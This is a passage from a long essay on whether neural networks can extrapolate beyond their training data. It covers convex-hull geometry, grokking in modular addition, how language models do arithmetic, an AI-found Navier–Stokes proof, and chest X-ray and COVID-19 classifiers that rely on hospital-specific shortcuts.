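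The chance that a new patient lies outside the hull rises quickly with the number of measurements. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training patients and takes 500 unrelated measurements of each. On any one measurement, a new patient has a 2 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher or lower than every training patient. Over 500 measurements, the chance of this happening at least once is 63 per cent, and any patient it happens to is outside the hull. Nearly all the others are outside too, because of unusual combinations of values. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* adds that when there are more measurements than patients, a new patient almost never falls inside. Similarly, three points in a room form a flat triangle, and a fourth point placed at random will almost never lie exactly in its plane.

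In a disc, 81 per cent of the area lies within nine-tenths of the distance from the centre to the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume does, or about 0.003 per cent, so nearly every point is close to the surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares this to dots around a circle, where a rubber band stretched around all the dots but one always leaves that one outside. New cases can therefore require extrapolation even when they come from exactly the same source as the training data.

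### How many examples would fill the hull

Balestriero and colleagues put a number on this with a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. In their version, as d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of N training points if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly lies outside if N is smaller. In 100 dimensions, this requires about 11 trillion examples. In ten dimensions it requires only 3.2, which can't be enough, because a hull in ten dimensions has no volume until it has at least 11 points.

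The formula is meant only for the limit of large d, but it is wrong even there. It comes from a 1988 theorem on a different question, how many points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. That happens long before the hull covers most of the distribution. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved how many points are needed before a new point is likely to land inside the hull. The number is roughly d^((d+1)/2) for a ball and e^(d/2) when each measurement independently follows a bell curve. These results also hold only in the limit of large d, so the figures for ten dimensions are only a rough guide.

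| Examples needed | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in Balestriero and colleagues | 3.2 | 11 trillion |
| Ball, from Bonnet and colleagues | about 316,000 | about 10¹⁰¹ |
| Bell curves, from Bonnet and colleagues | about 150 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

The mistake therefore understated their case. No hospital or car company will ever collect 10²¹ examples.

Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, and measurements often depend on one another. Balestriero and colleagues tested how this affects the number of examples needed to fill the data's hull. In one simulation, the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, and adding more dimensions around it did not change how many examples were needed. In another, the data followed a single curved line, so one number was enough to locate any point, but the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of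 dimensions the line curved through. Simple data can therefore have a hull that is almost impossible to fill if they curve through many dimensions.

### Photographs are nearly always outside

The team then measured how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images in MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. They reduced each image to a central patch or a smoothed, shrunken copy, and repeated the test with larger and larger versions. The share inside the hull fell exponentially as the size increased, and became negligible well before the versions reached full size. The largest patches held 147 numbers, less than 1 per cent of those in an ImageNet photograph.

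A network converts an image into a shorter list of features before assigning it a label, so it might still interpolate among those features. The team tested this with ResNet18, a standard image network that produces 512 features per image, after it had been trained on ImageNet. With ten features chosen at random, 90 per cent of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. For MNIST, the shares were 95, 52 and 14 per cent. They could not be higher with all 512 features, because an image inside the hull for all the features is also inside it for any subset of them.

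Balestriero and colleagues concluded that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. Their own simulation with flat data is an exception, but the conclusion holds for the photographs. Under the hull definition, then, image networks do not work by interpolating. They still label most of these test photographs correctly, so they do not fail whenever they extrapolate. Elton's claim that networks have "no hope" outside their data could be true only under a different definition of "outside".

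Most photographs are not very far outside the hull of the training data. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Roozbeh Yousefzadeh and Jessica Mollick found that every test image lay outside the hull in several collections, including some of medical images. In CIFAR-10, the distance from the test images to the hull ranged from 1 to 27 per cent of the hull's diameter. Being slightly outside may do little harm. The ReLU network that imitated x² was wrong by up to 0.25 inside its training range, but by only 0.11 at x = 3.1, just beyond the edge.

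Yousefzadeh and Mollick also replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point on the hull. A network that labelled more than 90 per cent of the originals correctly got only 33 per cent of the replacements right. By the hull definition, classifying the replacements is interpolation and classifying the originals is extrapolation, yet the network did far better on the originals. A likely reason is that points in the hull are weighted averages of photographs, and most of these averages don't resemble any picture a person would take. For example, averaging pictures of a face turned 10 degrees and 30 degrees gives two faint faces, not one face turned 20 degrees. Most of the replacement images looked vague to people as well.

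### Distance from the training examples

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted the geometry but argued that networks still interpolate. In a simple example, two units respond to an object's position along a track, each most strongly at a different position. As the object moves from one training position to another, the pair of responses traces a curve. The hull of the two training responses is the straight line between them, so the responses along the way fall outside it, even though the object is always between the two training positions on the track.

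To find the equivalent of the track inside real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 values into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct them, and fed the reconstructed values back into the original network. If the original network still labelled images as accurately as before, the compressed numbers had kept the information it needed to label them. On artificial data with a known number of dimensions, the method found the correct number.

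Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, and more accurate networks needed fewer. With four or eight numbers, almost all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and with 16, about half did. Bonnasse-Gahot found interpolation in a compressed version of the features, whereas Balestriero and colleagues had looked for it in the features themselves.

This part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because almost anything is inside the hull when there are few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found between 81 and 95 per cent of test images inside with ten features, even when the features came from an untrained network or from random arithmetic. The finding that so few numbers preserve the accuracy is more informative, but both tasks had only ten classes. The last layer's choice among ten classes depends on only nine combinations of the 128 values,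 so a bottleneck of about that size should be able to preserve it. A task with a thousand classes, such as ImageNet, might need many more dimensions, and Bonnasse-Gahot did not test one.

The second part of the reply is better supported. In the 16-dimensional space, where about half the test images were inside the hull, Bonnasse-Gahot could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would label an image correctly. Distance accounted for most of the predictive power, while the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. The network was likely to be right about an image close to a training example, even if the image was just outside the hull, and more likely to be wrong about one far from any example, even if it was inside. Distance also separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply in the better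 networks. The exception was a group of simple networks that did poorly on CIFAR-10, where some measures of distance did not show the pattern.

All of those test images came from the same collections as the training images. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a small test on images from a different source. A network trained on handwritten MNIST digits was tested on printed ones, with ten images of each digit. It did fairly well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits were more similar to the training digits. Two images counted as similar if a small change to the network's weights would change its answers to both in the same way.

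However, another experiment from the same work shows a weakness in measuring distance with a network's own features. After training on only the digits 0 to 4, the network did not place 7s in a clear group of their own, apparently because they look like 1s. Training had not required features that distinguish the two. A distance measure built on the network's features might therefore rate a 7 as familiar.

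In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) judges that both sides are probably right. Natural images fill only a thin, curved region, called a manifold, within the space of possible images. A new photograph can lie between known ones along the manifold and still be outside their hull. Freeborn thinks networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold, so a version of Elton's step 3 could still hold. But nobody has mapped the manifold of chest X-rays or street scenes, so this version is hard to test on a particular patient or car.

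Freeborn also describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a network to return whatever number it received. The network worked on new even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Marcus counts the odd numbers as outside the training set. They are outside its hull if the numbers are written in binary, because every even number ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1. But if each number is treated as a single quantity, 7 is inside the hull of 6 and 8, so whether an input counts as extrapolation depends on how engineers choose to represent it.

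### Patients in a table

The hull is more useful for patient records, which may hold a dozen measurements instead of 150,000, each with a meaning. Cao and Yousefzadeh (2023), in *Extrapolation and AI transparency*, argue that demands for explainable AI have overlooked the basic question of whether the model was extrapolating when it made each decision. In an earlier audit of datasets behind decisions about people, they found that models extrapolate frequently, and that the extent varies and can have social consequences.

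The audit projected each new patient onto the hull by finding the weighted average of training patients closest to that patient. If the distance between the two is zero, the patient is inside the hull. Otherwise, the difference between them shows which measurements put the patient outside, and by how much.

Suppose the training patients are aged 25 to 60, but the Hispanic patients among them are all 40 or younger. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is then outside the hull even though each value is within range, as with the 27-year-old with high blood pressure. If the table records Hispanic as 1 and everyone else as 0, a weighted average of the training patients can equal 1 in that column only if all the weight is on Hispanic patients, and their average age cannot be 50 if they are all 40 or younger.

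The projection is harder to interpret than the finding that the patient is outside the hull. If ten years of age count as much as the difference between 0 and 1, the closest point on the hull is a patient aged 48 who is 60 per cent Hispanic in the table's coding, and no such person exists. If one year counts as much as that difference, the closest point is almost exactly 50 years old and 50 per cent Hispanic. Changing the units never changes whether a patient is inside the hull, but it changes how far outside the patient is and which measurement seems responsible.

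Opinions differ on how practical the test is. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) proposes that models should disclose when they extrapolate, and describes the extra computation as negligible. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) points out that calculating the distance to the hull takes longer as the numbers of examples and features grow, which can limit its use in practice. The computing time is unlikely to matter much for a table of patients. The second paper also raises the more serious objection that hull membership is a yes-or-no test, even though a prediction just outside the hull may be trustworthy.

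### A working definition

Geographers face a similar problem when they use measurements from a few places to predict, say, vegetation across a continent. *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) offers a measure that suits medicine and driving better than the hull. It puts all the features on a common scale, gives more weight to those that matter more to the trained model, and finds the distance d from the new case to the nearest training case. It then divides d by the average distance between training cases:

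dissimilarity = d / average distance

A dissimilarity of 0 means the new case matches a training case exactly. In one illustration, the nearest training case is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the dissimilarity is about 1.07. The developers test the model by holding back one group of data at a time, and the method sets a limit on dissimilarity based on how far the held-back cases were from their nearest training case. If each group were a hospital, the limit would reflect the distances between hospitals.

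How closely the 50-year-old matches the training data depends heavily on the weights. If being Hispanic makes no difference to the risk being predicted, it should have no weight, and any 50-year-old in the training data is a close match. If it makes a large difference, perhaps because the groups differ in diet or access to care, the nearest useful match is a Hispanic patient of 40. The hull test has the same result in both cases.

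A single close match can also be a fluke or a labelling error. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of how many training cases lie within the limit. It also stresses that combinations of values matter. For example, a driving network's training data may include fog by day and clear roads at night but no fog at night.

For medicine and driving, the most useful definition of the region that the training data cover is the set of inputs with enough training examples close by, measured along the features that affect the right answer. Extrapolation means leaving that region. The convex hull is less useful because a car's camera delivers so many pixels that practically every frame is outside it, and an alarm based on the hull would go off almost constantly. Under the definition based on nearby examples, most frames can be inside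 the region and a few outside. This definition also excludes gaps in the middle of the data, which the hull includes, and it makes extrapolation a matter of degree.

This definition requires someone to decide which features matter, whereas a computer can check hull membership without any medical knowledge. Weights taken from the trained model don't settle the question, because if the model gives an important feature no weight, the distance will leave it out too. Doctors and engineers can list features themselves, but they may leave out one that nobody has thought of. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some feature on which the case was unusual and call the failure extrapolation. That explains the failure only if the developers had listed the feature, or had good reason to list it, before the accident.

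## Networks that learned a rule, from modular addition to new proofs

Step 2 of the argument is that networks do not extract general rules from their data. Elton contrasts them with scientists, who find regularities and build theories that hold in new situations. He thinks any regularities inside networks are "solely due to the data that was fed to them". To test this, researchers need a task with a known rule and a network small enough to analyze in detail.

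### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On an ordinary clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If a sum comes to 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30 per cent of these sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the sums it had not trained on jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers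 call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

The team then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It turns each number into a position on a circle. On one of its circles, the number n sits at 14n/113 of a full turn, ignoring complete turns, so 100 is at 140 degrees and 50 is at 70 degrees. These add up to 210 degrees, which is where 37 sits.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with an identity taught in school:

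cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 140 and 70 degrees this gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of 210 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and 210 degrees, so a perfect match scores 1.

One circle is not enough, because 45 is only 3 degrees from 37 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with multipliers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the circle for 35, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5, 45 gets 1.4, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

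Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else improved them. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with formulas built from sines and cosines did not change accuracy. Their account is a short mechanistic explanation in Elton's sense.

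They also followed the method as it formed. The network memorised answers during the first 1,400 passes. The circular method then formed over the next 8,000 passes, while the test score hardly moved. The score jumped only when the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a common part of training that pulls every weight towards zero, appears to cause this jump, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks' test scores never jumped. Whether a network learned a rule or only memorised a list therefore depended on the training procedure as well as the data.

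The experiment also shows that an exact fit to the training data is little evidence that a network has learned the rule. The network reproduced every training sum after 2,000 passes and after 20,000, but only the later version could solve sums it had not been trained on.

The experiment does not show that the network can extrapolate, because the held-out sums came from the same finite table as the training sums. Each number from 0 to 112 appeared in training about 34 times in each position, and the network has no input for 113 or anything larger. But copying from similar examples would not have worked. The sums most like 100 + 50 are the other sums that contain 100 or 50, and their answers are spread across the whole range from 0 to 112. Step 2 is therefore false for this network, and the experiment does not test step 3.

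Earlier analyses of multiplication on the same clock found a jumble of all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on this clock. For example, 7 is 3⁸ and 81 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3¹², which is 2. This network looked messy only because of how it was analyzed, but Elton may still be right to expect networks trained on a messy world to be messy inside.

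### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and what they learn is harder to describe. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models, including two versions of Llama 3, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". When a model works out 226 − 68, one unit responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each unit slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model answers 158 because that number ends up with the highest score.

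To test this, they switched off all the units belonging to one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The problems that the model got wrong had no shortage of relevant units, but those units contributed less to the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in some of the same models. The models store the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of spiral, where height increases with the number and the position around the spiral repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. To add, they appear to rotate these positions much as the small transformer does. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal record of a number with a point on their fitted spiral, the point was about 86 per cent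 as effective as the real record at restoring the right answer. However, the researchers could not isolate the step that performs the rotation, and the evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 than for the other two models.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 is one of Nikankin's heuristics, and its response also repeats every ten steps around the spiral. The remaining dispute is whether such pieces form a single method. Both teams tested only small numbers, so neither result shows what happens with long ones.

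*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

The component for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, for example, the model predicts the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared by, in effect, adding 36 to 1959. When the team replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had learned arithmetic general enough to use in a bibliography, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks only compare a new case with similar stored ones.

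When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. This supports Elton's step 4, because the explanation gives the right answer but misdescribes the mechanism. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts are simplified.

### Longer numbers

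A person who knows the rule for addition can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, asking each model for only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer.

Most of the wrong answers came from lining up the digits wrongly or from getting a carry wrong in a borderline column, for instance by carrying a one when the digits added up to only 9. Together these mistakes accounted for 63 per cent of GPT-5's errors, 88 per cent of Claude's and 92 per cent of Gemini's. The carrying mistakes looked random and independent of one another. If a model gets 1 per cent of borderline columns wrong in this way, it will get a sum with 20 of them right only 82 per cent of the time.

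The ReLU network left the parabola in a straight line because it had no way to produce the right curve. These models fail differently. They mostly follow the right procedure but make occasional mistakes, and longer sums give them more chances to make one. Some errors also come from how they process numbers. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three, and with long numbers it did better when the length was a multiple of three.

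Models do far better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2 per cent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8 per cent with maximal reasoning. Their errors also depend on which steps they use. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), Gemini Pro's accuracy on plain addition varied erratically with length, perhaps because it used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the errors followed a smooth curve.

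Newer models can calculate with much longer numbers. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the models can't have memorised the products. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked just like its correct ones.

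### A proof of an open problem

A network can find the rule for arithmetic in its training text, but not the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine explains that this is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

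According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published the translation, so anyone can run the check.

One could describe this proof as interpolation. Each line follows from earlier lines by a kind of step that mathematicians have used many times, so every step could resemble the training examples. Only the arrangement is new, much as a 300-digit sum is a new arrangement of familiar columns. People may also have guided some of the work. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took on the proof after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

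But a user of a network mainly cares whether it can be right about a case whose answer it could not have copied. The solution to an open problem is not in the training text, and blending known proofs does not usually produce a valid one, so in that sense the agents extrapolated. Human mathematicians also combine known steps. If that counts as interpolation, then interpolation can solve problems no one had solved before, and being limited to it is no reason to expect failure. Either way, Elton's claim that networks have "no hope" beyond their training distribution is wrong about mathematics.

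The proof is much weaker evidence against step 2, because it does not show what the model learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. A large model might find a proof with a general method, many heuristics or a mixture of the two.

### Marcus on outliers

Gary Marcus, who ran the even-numbers experiment described earlier, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on unusual cases. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls current machine learning "lousy at outliers". In experiments he published in 1998, small networks generalised slightly beyond their training examples and then made systematic errors. He blames the "localism" of their training, which ties what a network learns to the region its examples came from.

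Marcus's main driving example is a crash involving an overturned double trailer. According to the computer scientist Phil Koopman, the car's system had not been trained on pictures of overturned double trailers and so did not recognize this one. A person would have seen that something big was in the way. Marcus says a driver needs an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", that applies to a trailer at any angle. People seem to have such rules for language, since they can put the invented verb "outgorbachev" in the past tense the first time they hear it.

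Marcus also used arithmetic as an example, writing that language models make mistakes on large multiplications because no training set can sample them all, while a calculator makes none. This is out of date for products of up to 20 digits, on which Mohsenvand found three models that made no errors. The best current evidence for Marcus's view is that those same models still fail on very long sums, without any sign of it. The errors that Bie and colleagues found on borderline carries fit his explanation less well. A column that adds up to 9 is about as familiar as an input can be, so a model that gets it wrong is applying a rule unreliably, not failing because the input is unfamiliar.

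Marcus thinks a reliable system needs symbolic rules alongside a network, and Mohsenvand built one along those lines. In Sketchpad, a small language model receives only three cells of a written calculation at a time and fills in the next digit, while an ordinary program moves it from column to column. The procedures can produce only 2,446 different inputs, so Mohsenvand checked the model on every one. A computer-checked proof then guarantees that the model's steps are correct for numbers of any length, provided that the ordinary program works correctly. Sketchpad got all 220 problems right. As with the shortest-route networks described earlier, the extrapolation comes from structure that people built in. Mohsenvand also proved that if each step can depend on all the previous ones, as in a language model's written reasoning, no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee.

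### Checking an answer before relying on it

An AI system's failures matter less in mathematics than in most fields. Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in every thousand attempts. In 10,000 attempts it will almost certainly find at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out from the failures. The failures use computing time, but nobody has to rely on them.

A hospital cannot use a network in this way. If 10,000 agents gave different readings of a chest X-ray, no program could identify the correct one. The doctor may have to wait for a biopsy, or for the disease to progress, to find out. Even a network that read 217 of 220 X-rays correctly would give three patients wrong readings that looked like all the others. A car has even less time, because it must act on its reading of the street within a second or so, and the first sign of a mistake may be a collision.

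Sketchpad's kind of guarantee doesn't extend to medicine or driving either. It depends on listing every view the model could receive, along with the right response to each. That is possible for columns of digits, but nobody can list every scan or street scene. A hospital can compare the network's readings with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. This gives an error rate for patients like those in the test, but patients at another hospital may be different.

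## Chest X-ray classifiers moved to other hospitals

External validation means testing a medical model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran what they believed was the first such test of networks that read X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

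The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
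| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their scores fell less in Indiana, and those drops could have been chance, since Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The network trained on data from both hospitals had by far the best score at those hospitals, 0.931, but also the largest drop in Indiana.

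The network trained on pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined patients, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. Pooling had hardly improved its ability to tell patients with pneumonia from those without it within a hospital. The gain came from comparing patients across the two hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, and the labelling there was also more liberal. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

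When the pooled network was set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, it raised false alarms for 29 per cent of patients without pneumonia at the two training hospitals and 77 per cent in Indiana.

### Recognising the hospital

A network can use the difference in disease rates only if it can identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the image could be identified without it. When the team divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty. Differences in scanners, processing or file compression may leave traces all over an image.

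Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). A hospital that builds a network only for its own use can therefore have this problem too.

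The evidence so far does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues tested this with training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 per cent at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the two rates gave AUCs of 0.849 and 0.683 respectively.

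The experiment is strong evidence that unequal disease rates inflate a network's score at the hospitals it was trained on. The evidence that they lower its score at other hospitals is weaker, because with so few Indiana cases the true value of the 0.641 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. In the original data, the pooled network scored higher in Indiana than either of the other two networks, though the margins of error overlap.

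### COVID-19 images from separate collections

There was a more extreme imbalance in 2020, when researchers rushed to build networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, and many teams took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore also separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it. Joseph Janizek, who studied these networks at the University of Washington, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the university's Allen School (2021).

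DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. They assembled their first dataset in the common way, combining 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic with 408 images, mostly of COVID-19, from scientific publications and websites. The second seemed safer because both its COVID-19 images and its other images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

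Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Guessing gives 0.5, so they lost about half their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues expected networks trained on the Spanish dataset to do better, but their AUC fell from 0.995 on Spanish images to 0.70 on the first dataset.

The team's heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19.

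Heat maps can mislead, so the team also edited the images. In one X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, they replaced the left-right marker with one from a COVID-19 image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. Putting the marker from the first X-ray on the COVID-19 image lowered the estimate for that image only to about 99 per cent. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by more than 600. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

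The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. The team trained another network to turn images without COVID-19 into convincing COVID-19 images. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and borders. To check whether the gap arose because the collections defined COVID-19 differently, the team recounted the Spanish cases, keeping only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and the gap remained.

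These networks probably harmed few patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one such model, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

### Learning the wrong feature

Elton attributes failures like these to inputs unlike the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many seemingly unrelated failures come instead from networks relying on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere.

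In the simplest example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used the shape, the position or the number of white pixels, which was lower for moons because they were smaller. It learned the position. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

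A small example shows why training can favour a shortcut over a genuine sign of disease. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, one per patient. Pneumonia affects 900 of the patients at A and 100 of those at B. Each hospital's X-rays carry its own style of marker. Cloudy lungs are a genuine but imperfect sign of pneumonia, visible in 80 per cent of patients who have it and 20 per cent of those who don't.

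A network that uses only the lungs is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 patients, while one that uses only the marker, labeling everyone at A as sick and everyone at B as healthy, is right for 1,800. Combining the two signs doesn't improve on this. Among A's patients with clear lungs, 180 have pneumonia and 80 do not, so "sick" is still the better answer. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for these two hospitals therefore ignores the lungs, and it would also score highest in a test on new patients from A and B.

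The hospitals then lend the network to hospital C, where 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the technicians use A's style of marker. The network relies on the marker, so it labels everyone as sick and is right for 100 patients. It would have been right for 800 if it had relied on the lungs. If C used B's marker instead, the network would label everyone as healthy. It would be right for 900 patients but miss every case of pneumonia.

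*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of failure structural, because the shortcut is the better predictor for patients like those in training. It cites a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Underspecification is a separate problem, in which the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. If cloudy lungs indicated the right answer 90 per cent of the time in the example, the lungs and the marker would each give 1,800 right answers, and chance during training could determine which one the network used.

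D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting weights. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two networks estimated probabilities almost equally reliably on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one. An engineer with only the standard test results could not have known which of the ten to choose.

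The X-ray failures look mostly structural, since the source of an image predicted its label better than the lungs did. But the pneumonia network still had an AUC of 0.805 when all the patients were at Mount Sinai, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the network did reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

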